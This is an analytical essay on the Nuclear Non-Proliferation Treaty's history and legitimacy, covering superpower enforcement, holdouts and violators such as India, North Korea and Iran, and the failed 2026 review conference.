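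Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea, and again in 2022 with a full invasion. The memorandum obliged the other signatories to consult, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. It did not oblige them to fight. Ukraine had only this document, while South Korea had tens of thousands of American soldiers on its territory, whom Washington could not have ignored in a war. A state that asks for a side deal today therefore has reason to want allied troops stationed on its territory.

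### Why the superpowers could afford to enforce the ban

In each of these cases, one or both superpowers spent money or diplomatic effort on a single state. They could not have done that for every country able to build a bomb. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) use this limit to reconcile two popular views of the NPT. One is that it is a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unequal rule on everyone else. The other is that it is a grand bargain, which most states accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. Coe and Vaynman argue that each view is right about some members. The superpowers coerced a few states, and could do so only because most of the others complied willingly.

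As a hypothetical example, suppose that twenty states could build a bomb, that coercing each one not to would take the superpowers 10 units of effort, and that preventing any increase in the number of nuclear powers would be worth 60 units to them. Coercing all twenty would take 200, so they would not try. But if sixteen of the twenty are content to go without the bomb as long as the others do too, only four need coercing, which takes 40. The sixteen stay willing only while they expect the superpowers to stop the four, since a rival might be among them. If enforcement looks doubtful and three of the sixteen change their minds, the effort needed rises to 70 and enforcement is no longer worthwhile, which gives the remaining thirteen a reason to reconsider too.

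Both superpowers had to take part, because if the United States restrained its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own, Moscow would gain the advantage. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it and placed the burden on other states. The superpowers could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. By this account, they changed their minds because France and China became more troublesome allies as they became nuclear powers. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with evidence from the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

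The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald, doubts this explanation of the timing. He thinks the superpowers turned to non-proliferation because each could by then destroy the other and they needed to stabilise Europe, where Moscow's main worry was a West German bomb. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that a bomb in India or Pakistan would not cause serious international tension. When India tested in 1974, Moscow refrained from criticising it. Nuti's examples do not contradict the theory's arithmetic, but they show that the superpowers chose whom to coerce according to their other interests, so a state's chance of escaping coercion depended on which powers needed its friendship.

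The theory also doesn't easily explain what happened after the Cold War. The CSIS essay points out that China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty after the Cold War ended, and that members extended it in 1995, when there was no longer a Soviet Union to collude with. Russia did still cooperate with the United States on Ukraine's warheads.

Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* extends his argument about expectations from joining to compliance. Years with few violations keep a state confident that others are complying, but a run of violations can destroy that confidence and, with it, the state's own willingness to comply. Kaplow finds strong support for this effect in data on breaches of the nuclear rules. This suggests that a good record could sustain compliance for some time after the incumbents stop cooperating to enforce the rules, but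 would offer little protection once several states have cheated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) judged the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China dim. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) argues that their rivalry is now eroding the regime.

### How much of the restraint came from the treaty

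Sceptics think the treaty does not restrain its members, because the states that join would have gone without nuclear weapons anyway. Earlier statistical studies have not settled the question. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts thirteen quantitative studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few states have ever built a bomb, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's result.

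A simple comparison of treaty members and non-members can mislead. Suppose the treaty has no effect. Ninety states have no interest in nuclear weapons and ten are interested, and five of those ten will pursue them whether or not they join.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested states | 80 | 10 |
| Interested states | 4 | 6 |
| States that pursue the weapon | 2 | 3 |
| Share that pursue it | 2.4% | 18.8% |

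Non-members pursue nuclear weapons almost eight times as often as members, even though the treaty has not influenced any state. A researcher who knew which states were interested in the weapons would compare the four interested members with the six interested non-members. Half of each group pursued them, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the treaty had no effect.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to compare NPT members with otherwise similar non-members from 1970 to 2000. The paper treats each country in each year as one observation. It uses the country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matches member and non-member observations that are similar on this and other measures. In a regression on the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year is 6.65% for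 non-members and 1.14% for members.

The correction works only to the extent that the measured characteristics reveal what governments want. Governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it, so two countries may look identical in the data while one has a secret plan. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem, and their tests suggest that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result. CSIS calls their result the most credible statistical answer so far but suspects that the question may be unanswerable, since nobody can assign treaty membership at random or rerun history without the NPT.

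Selection is one source of bias in comparisons between members and non-members, and the treaty's effect on non-members may be another. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty also restrains some non-members, because a state whose rivals have joined has less need of a bomb. The comparison misses that benefit and so understates the treaty's effect. Superpower pressure can lead it to overstate the effect. Such data count South Korea after 1978 as a treaty member that pursued no weapons, but South Korea had earlier sought a bomb while a member, and it took American pressure to stop it. The treaty did contribute to that pressure by giving inspectors access and making a secret programme a breach of a promise. A regression cannot determine how much of South Korea's restraint after 1978 was due to the treaty and how much to American pressure.

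## States that stayed outside the nuclear treaty, broke it or left it

American pressure could stop South Korea's nuclear weapons program because South Korea depended on American troops. India had no such protector in 1968, when it decided not to sign the NPT. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear device two years later.

### Why India refused

In public, Indian diplomats based their case mainly on equality. In 1965 they helped persuade the UN General Assembly to resolve that any nonproliferation treaty should balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final text did not, and India called it discriminatory.

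India also had a security motive. After China's test, India asked the other nuclear powers for protection against a Chinese nuclear attack. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would only offer to take such a threat to the UN Security Council.

The two motives are hard to separate, because the disarmament India demanded would have removed China's bomb along with the others. But India also sought a security guarantee, which would have left the treaty just as unequal, and this suggests that safety mattered a good deal. Nobody knows whether India would have signed if it had received a guarantee.

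India's first test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion and did not test again for twenty-four years. In 1996 it refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans test explosions by every member, but the five recognised powers had already carried out some 2,000 tests between them and India only one. India objected that the treaty set no date for disarmament and also cited national security.

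India tested five more devices in May 1998. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that India had to contend with a nuclear-armed China, which had attacked it in 1962, and with Pakistan. A few months later Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, published an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

### Pakistan and Israel

Pakistan stayed out of the treaty because India did, and repeatedly offered to join if India would. It lost its eastern half in a war with India in December 1971, and its new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started a weapons programme within weeks. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan later returned from the Netherlands with designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

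The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over its enrichment plant. That December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. The historian Hal Brands, writing in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald, quotes the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, who said at the time that the United States still objected to the programme but would "now set that aside for the time being". Washington cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. By then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in May 1998.

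Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Historians generally believe that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding in 1969 that Nixon would stop pressing Israel to join the treaty and Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. Brands thinks that American pressure of this kind may have helped to keep nuclear weapons from appearing openly in the Middle East. If so, the United States held Israel to a weaker rule after failing to get it to join the treaty. This undermined the treaty's claim to treat all newcomers alike, and Arab members have complained about Israel's position ever since.

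### Iraq and Libya

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and Libya in 1975, and both later sought the bomb in secret. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was under international safeguards. Iraq stayed in the treaty and put far more people and money into hidden enrichment plants. Inspectors kept checking the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha complex while scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there.

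After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to search almost anywhere in Iraq. They uncovered its nuclear weapons programme and dismantled the plants. Saddam Hussein's government never restarted the programme, but it did not convince the United States of that, and American and British forces invaded in 2003 partly to remove weapons that no longer existed.

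Libya bought its equipment from a smuggling network that Khan ran alongside Pakistan's own programme. In October 2003, several months into Libya's secret talks with the American and British governments, Western agencies seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for the country. Muammar Gaddafi renounced Libya's nuclear weapons programme in December, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year. He had given up little, since many of the centrifuges were still in their crates and Libya had few engineers who could run them.

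When the bombing of Libya began in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a way of preparing it for invasion. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi later that year, and the rebels killed him.

### North Korea and the withdrawal clause

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member alone makes this judgement. It must give every other member and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. This gives the Council time to respond, but any of its five permanent members can veto a response.

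North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two more sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises and bias among the inspectors. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which its partners never completed.

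That side deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, because only one day of the old notice period remained. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

Lawyers have disputed the exit on several grounds. Article X does not provide for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later. If the announcement of January 2003 counted as a new notice, North Korea remained a member until 10 April. It is also doubtful whether North Korea properly notified all the other members, and whether a state already in breach can escape its obligations by leaving. The argument for accepting the exit is that Article X leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, and that the three-month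 notice period ended long ago whichever start date is used.

The treaty's members have never ruled on whether North Korea is still a member. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. The Security Council also avoided the question in 2006, when it demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement" of withdrawal. The Council's sanctions apply whether or not North Korea is a member.

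The bigger weakness is that a state can import reactors and learn to enrich uranium as a member, then give notice of withdrawal and keep the equipment and knowledge. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state which withdraws remains responsible for earlier violations. It also encouraged exporters to write contracts that let them demand their equipment back if the buyer leaves the treaty. Both measures make leaving less attractive, but a contract alone would not be enough to repossess a reactor from an unwilling government.

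### India's return to nuclear trade

India's 1974 test showed exporters that a buyer outside the treaty could turn civilian equipment into a bomb. Seven of them, including France, which had not joined the NPT, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called for inspections of the goods sold and a promise that the buyer would not use them in any nuclear explosive, peaceful or otherwise. In 1992 the group added the condition that ruled India out, inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear material. India had little uranium of its own, and by the mid-2000s its power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel.

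In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade. The United States wanted a closer partnership with India, partly to balance China. The plan required changes to American law, an inspection agreement between India and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the consent of every member of the suppliers' group. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher terms, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way under American pressure on 6 September 2008, after India had publicly repeated its pledge not to test. Instead of ending trade automatically, the group's waiver lets members call for consultations if circumstances require them.

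| What India undertook | What India kept |
|---|---|
| To place 14 of 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent inspection | Eight power reactors and its experimental breeder programme outside inspection |
| To sign an Additional Protocol for its civilian programme | All its military plants, and the right to decide which future reactors are civilian |
| To continue its voluntary halt to testing | The legal freedom to test |
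| To support talks on a treaty banning the production of bomb material | The right to go on producing it in the meantime |
| To follow the suppliers' export guidelines and not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology | Its nuclear weapons |

Supporters argued that denying India nuclear trade for thirty years had not disarmed it and would not do so now. They said a deal would at least put more reactors under inspection and commit a capable exporter to the suppliers' rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported it for similar reasons. But India had already stopped testing in 1998 and had mostly kept its nuclear technology to itself, so several of its undertakings required little change.

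Critics answered that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes a year and its power reactors need 380, which leaves 20 for its military. If it imports 250 tonnes for the inspected reactors, it has 270 tonnes of its own uranium to spare, and inspectors will have seen nothing improper. How much uranium India has freed for weapons in this way is not public.

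The critics also worried that other states might come to expect a reward even if they armed. In Verdier's model, described earlier, the incumbents had to offer a state with an intense rivalry a reward of 5 to give up the bomb. If that state believes it has a one-in-five chance of getting the reward even after arming, it expects to lose only four-fifths of the reward by refusing, so the incumbents must offer 6.25. Its compliance was worth only 6 to them, so they would leave it out of the regime.

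No member has cited India's exemption as its reason for leaving the treaty or building a bomb. The visible damage is among suppliers and states outside the treaty. China later sold Pakistan more reactors despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule, saying that an older contract covered them, and American objections carried less weight because Washington had obtained an exception for its own partner. In 2011 the group restored part of the restriction by allowing sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology only to NPT members.

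India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, the year it entered the Missile Technology Control Regime, but China blocked the application. A government that opposed unequal clubs on principle would probably not have applied. India's argument about equality may have been sincere, but a better position for India largely satisfied it.

### Iran inside the treaty

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon until 2003. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and UN sanctions followed.

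In 2015 Iran reached a side deal with the United States, Russia, China, Germany, Britain and France. For fifteen years, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted closer inspection. In return the others lifted sanctions. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran had kept to the limits when President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% usually needed for a bomb.

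On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports that Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and that the United States soon joined. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks. At 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so the stock could supply ten. It believes that more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium survived at one site, which would be enough for four.

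Iran responded by restricting inspections. A law of 2 July 2025 suspended cooperation with the agency, and the next day the foreign minister said Iran remained committed to the treaty, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). Rasanah's *Iran at a Nuclear Crossroads* describes how the two sides then worked out a limited arrangement for inspections, which Iran ended after another critical resolution in November.

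The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. On 18 June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Trump declared the ceasefire void on 8 July and American forces resumed their strikes, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported. On 9 September, the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action there. Iran still refuses to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) quotes the Iranian government as calling routine inspection under continuing attack "irrational".

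Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty but has not done so. It made the threat when Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Threatens to Quit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Three days after Israel's first strikes in 2025, its parliament was preparing an exit bill, according to Reuters' *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT* (2025). Flatoff's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026) reports that a member of parliament introduced another in 2026, weeks before the treaty's review conference. By late November several bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership, a senior member of parliament told the Russian agency RIA Novosti (2026).

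On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran was still a party to the treaty, was committed to its obligations and had received no decision to withdraw, the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported. Even a notice of withdrawal sent the next day could not take effect before late February, so Iran remains a member in December 2026.

### Whether attacks on a member drive others out

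Baghaei has also made the case for leaving. He argued in October, in remarks carried by Sputnik, that Iran had belonged to the treaty since 1970 and kept its obligations, yet had suffered military attack and the assassination of its scientists. North Korea left, built the bomb and has not been invaded. Libya gave up its programme and Iraq lost its own, and foreign forces later helped overthrow both governments. The treaty's members did not come to Iran's defence. The draft text for the 2026 conference sidestepped the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites to improve the chances of agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

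The comparison leaves out how these states differed. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China before it had a bomb, so attacking it was already dangerous. Iran's enemies pointed to its stock of near-weapons-grade uranium, not its treaty membership. Most members have no such stock, and a government that does might decide to stop hedging. Baghaei's claim of full compliance conflicts with the board's finding, although that finding gave no country the right to bomb Iran.

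Leaving the treaty can be more dangerous than staying, because a state that gives notice signals that it may want a bomb while it still has none. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, published a call for the United States and Israel to destroy Iran's remaining nuclear assets if the country withdraws.

Suppose a state expects a 5% chance of attack in each year that it stays in the treaty. If it leaves, it needs two years to build a weapon and faces a 40% chance of attack in each of them, after which the weapon keeps it safe. Leaving then carries a 64% risk of attack, about the same as staying for twenty years. If the state could finish a weapon in six months, the risk of leaving would fall to about 23%, about the same as staying for five years. Leaving is therefore most tempting to states that already have enriched uranium, which are also the states their enemies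 are most likely to strike.

Iran's conduct suggests that it sees the danger of leaving the treaty. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) cites analysts who think that threatening to quit may give Tehran more leverage than quitting would. Sputnik reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said Iran could leave if the attacks resume. This makes continued membership something Iran can bargain with.

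No state left the treaty after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the members still reached consensus at their 1985 review conference (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). Iraq stayed in the treaty and continued its nuclear work in secret. Iran has also stayed, but it is openly shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, reports that the agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, but they also left the agency not knowing where the uranium is.

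The effects of an Iranian withdrawal might spread further than those of the attacks have. The Iran scholar Sina Azodi argues in ExchangeMonitor's *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns* (2026) that a withdrawal could lead neighbouring states to reconsider their own commitments even if Iran did not immediately build a weapon. Saudi Arabia is the most likely to follow. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would develop a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

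## The disarmament promise and the nuclear treaty's legitimacy

Iran complains that the NPT failed to protect it, but many more members complain that the five recognised nuclear powers have not disarmed. Article VI, in which every member promises to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, let the treaty's sponsors present its inequality as temporary. A government that renounced the bomb in 1970 could tell its public that the five would disarm later.

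The superpowers made this promise at the urging of other states. Their matching drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed an article on it, and Sweden later pressed for the words "at an early date". The superpowers accepted both but would not list any measures, so members have argued ever since about what would count as keeping the promise. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the duty includes bringing disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, later sued all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan reached a hearing, and in 2016 the court dismissed all three without deciding whether anyone had broken the promise. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding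 vote.

### What the excluded states gave up in 1995

The treaty's initial term ran out in 1995, and extending it required a majority. Canada collected signatures from more than a hundred of the 178 members in favor of an indefinite extension, so the nuclear powers would have won a vote. But a contested vote would have permanently bound dozens of states to a decision they had opposed. South Africa proposed a package that everyone could accept without voting. The table shows what the excluded states received, including the Middle East resolution that Arab governments had demanded.

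| Promise in 1995 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by the end of 1996 | Opened for signature on time, but still not in force |
| Early talks on banning the production of bomb material | Stalled since the mid-1990s |
| Efforts towards a Middle East without nuclear weapons | No such zone, and Israel is still outside the NPT |
| More thorough reviews of the treaty every five years | No agreed outcome in 2005, 2015, 2022 or 2026 |

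Nine states are keeping the test ban from taking effect by not ratifying it. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that they include the United States, Russia and China.

The nuclear powers got their side of this exchange immediately and permanently, but later governments could ignore the promises made to the excluded states. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states had wanted to extend the treaty by twenty-five years at a time. The next decision would then have come in 2020, and the nuclear powers would have had to show some progress on disarmament by that date.

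The excluded states' loss is easy to exaggerate, though. Most of them wanted the treaty to continue because it restrained their neighbours, so a threat to let it lapse would have been hard to believe.

### Larger promises and a shrinking, then growing, stockpile

In 2000 the members agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, and the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. One step was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. At the 2005 conference the Bush administration would not reaffirm the steps, and the members agreed on nothing of substance. In 2010 they agreed on a 64-point action plan and promised a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but that conference never took place. According to the Arms Control Association, the United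 States blocked agreement in 2015 over a new proposal for the Middle East conference. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops had occupied.

The nuclear powers have made large cuts to their arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it had 12,187 in January 2026. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and came through agreements between Washington and Moscow. The total is still falling, but only because states are dismantling old warheads faster than they are adding new ones. The number in military stockpiles, available for use, rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. Of these, 4,012 were deployed with missile and aircraft units, and SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) estimates that just over half of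 those deployed were on high alert.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. That deal would have expired in August. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for Russian state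 media, but their statement does not limit any country's arsenal.

The United States wants China in any new talks. China has the fastest-growing arsenal, but even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026). China's delegate told the NPT conference that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others. Non-nuclear members have long said much the same about all five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, including China.

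### The 2026 review conference

The conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft unusually early and then revised it four times, cutting it from 13 pages to 8. The table compares earlier wording with the final draft. It draws on the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* and Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026).

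| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's nuclear programme | Support for a diplomatic solution and full cooperation with inspectors | A statement that Iran can never acquire nuclear weapons, in a paragraph still in brackets |
| Attacks on nuclear sites | Concern about the attacks on Iran, by name | Concern about attacks on peaceful nuclear sites in general |
| American and Russian arsenals | A call to keep to New START's limits | No mention of the limits |
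| North Korea | Concern about its weapons programme | No mention |
| Nuclear weapons based in allied countries | A note that members were discussing the practice | No mention |
| Reports by the five nuclear powers | A session on each at review conferences, with questions sent in advance | Discussion in private, and only in the next review cycle |

Most of the deletions answered objections from particular governments. Russia opposed the paragraph on North Korea and another about safety at Zaporizhzhia. NATO governments objected to the one on weapons in allied countries. The United States considered the old bilateral framework with Russia out of date. But the five nuclear-weapon states worked together on the text about their own disarmament. They removed calls to begin negotiations, and even a call to pursue discussions urgently, leaving a request for "constructive dialogue". The final draft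 also omitted the first draft's principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The excluded states understood that principle to be what they had agreed to in 1995.

The United States insisted on the sentence that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Article II of the treaty already forbids every non-nuclear member to acquire nuclear weapons. Read literally, "never" goes further, because it would bind Iran even if it used its right to leave the treaty. The sentence also named a single non-nuclear state in a document that required very little of the five nuclear-weapon states.

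Viet could have put the text to the conference and made one side object in public. He chose not to, so no state formally blocked it. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations account. Chatham House also lists Iran as an objector.

The non-nuclear members won a few points. They kept strong support for the test ban in the final draft, despite American opposition. They also kept a reference to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which France had said it could not accept. Separately, 116 states joined a statement on disarmament education. China's delegate still called the NPT the cornerstone of non-proliferation and disarmament, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that members' legal obligations were unchanged.

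The decisive quarrels in the three failures since 2010 were about the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, and a nuclear power was a party to each. None of the failures began with an excluded state refusing a weak promise on disarmament, so they are poor evidence that unfairness is wrecking the treaty. But Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an account of the final day, that the diluted text left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it passed. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said afterwards that it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers.

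### Protest by rule-making

The excluded states can't amend the NPT without the five nuclear-weapon states, so in 2017 a majority of them wrote their own treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of non-nuclear governments that campaigned on what nuclear explosions do to people. Parties to the treaty may not make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host anyone else's, or encourage others to do any of these things.

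The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) now has 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica, together just over half of the world's states. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and Kazakhstan have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has, and neither has any NATO country, Japan, South Korea or Australia. An American ally that joined would have to stop relying on American nuclear weapons for its defence. Recruitment has also slowed. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that about three and a half years after opening for signature, the treaty fell behind the pace at which states had joined the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

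The ban has not removed any warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that its text does not specify who would verify disarmament if a nuclear-armed state joined. But the ban has changed what many governments will say together. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that its members ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also took nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News, though consensus was easier to reach without the nuclear powers present.

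No state has left the NPT for the new treaty. The new treaty gives dissatisfied states another place to direct their efforts, and some may eventually regard it as a replacement for the NPT.

### Four supports of the nuclear regime

The political scientists Gibbons and Herzog (2022) attribute the nuclear regime's success to its wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and fairness. They argue that American leadership sustained much of this, while Moscow helped or at least did not interfere, and that rivalry among three great powers now puts all four at risk.

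Membership has held up best. The NPT has 191 members by the UN's count, but many joined for reasons that had little to do with disarmament. In 1978 an Indonesian minister, B. J. Habibie, urged parliament to ratify the treaty, arguing that membership would lead to talks on nuclear technology. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988 under American pressure, after buying Chinese missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads. A government that joined to get reactors or to placate Washington has no obvious reason to leave just because the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their arsenals.

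The regime used to adapt after a shock. India's 1974 test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to stricter inspections. North Korea's exit prompted an American proposal to tighten the treaty's withdrawal clause, but the proposal made little progress at the 2010 conference. In 2026 the treaty's members could not agree even on how to run reviews.

Enforcement has weakened too. Russia and China once helped impose sanctions on North Korea and negotiate limits with Iran, but the Quincy Institute says both now obstruct such efforts. They have also agreed to supply nuclear technology to countries that refuse the Additional Protocol on inspections. Russia is building reactors in Egypt, for example, so Egypt can refuse the protocol without giving up nuclear power.

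Gibbons and Herzog consider unfairness the most serious of the four threats. But the treaty has always had two classes of member, and it still gained most of its members and was extended permanently. Their argument is stronger if whether the inequality is shrinking matters more than the inequality itself. While treaties were shrinking the two largest arsenals, non-nuclear states could believe the inequality was temporary. That is harder to believe in 2026, the first year since 1972 without agreed limits on either arsenal.

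### Defection or weaker cooperation

No state has publicly cited the five's failure to disarm as its reason for leaving the treaty or building a bomb. North Korea and Iran both gave other reasons. The most persistent critics of the five, such as Austria, Ireland and Mexico, are among the countries least likely to want nuclear weapons. Interest in a bomb is stronger in South Korea, where polls have found about 70% of the public in favour. South Koreans live next to a nuclear-armed enemy and have reason to worry that American protection might fail, so rapid American disarmament could increase their support for a bomb of their own.

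One announced withdrawal from the treaty in 56 years is too few to reveal a gradual loss of commitment. Refusals to cooperate are more common, and some look like protest. Brazil and Egypt, long-standing critics of the nuclear powers, were among the states still refusing the Additional Protocol in 2021. Their motives are mixed. Egypt objects to Israel's position outside the treaty, and Brazil has enrichment technology that it would rather not show to inspectors.

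The excluded states have cooperated with enforcement more than their complaints suggest. States other than the five nuclear powers cast at least 20 of the 23 votes to report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, while Russia and China voted against. The recent weakness in enforcement therefore seems to stem more from rivalry among the incumbents than from resentment among the excluded states.

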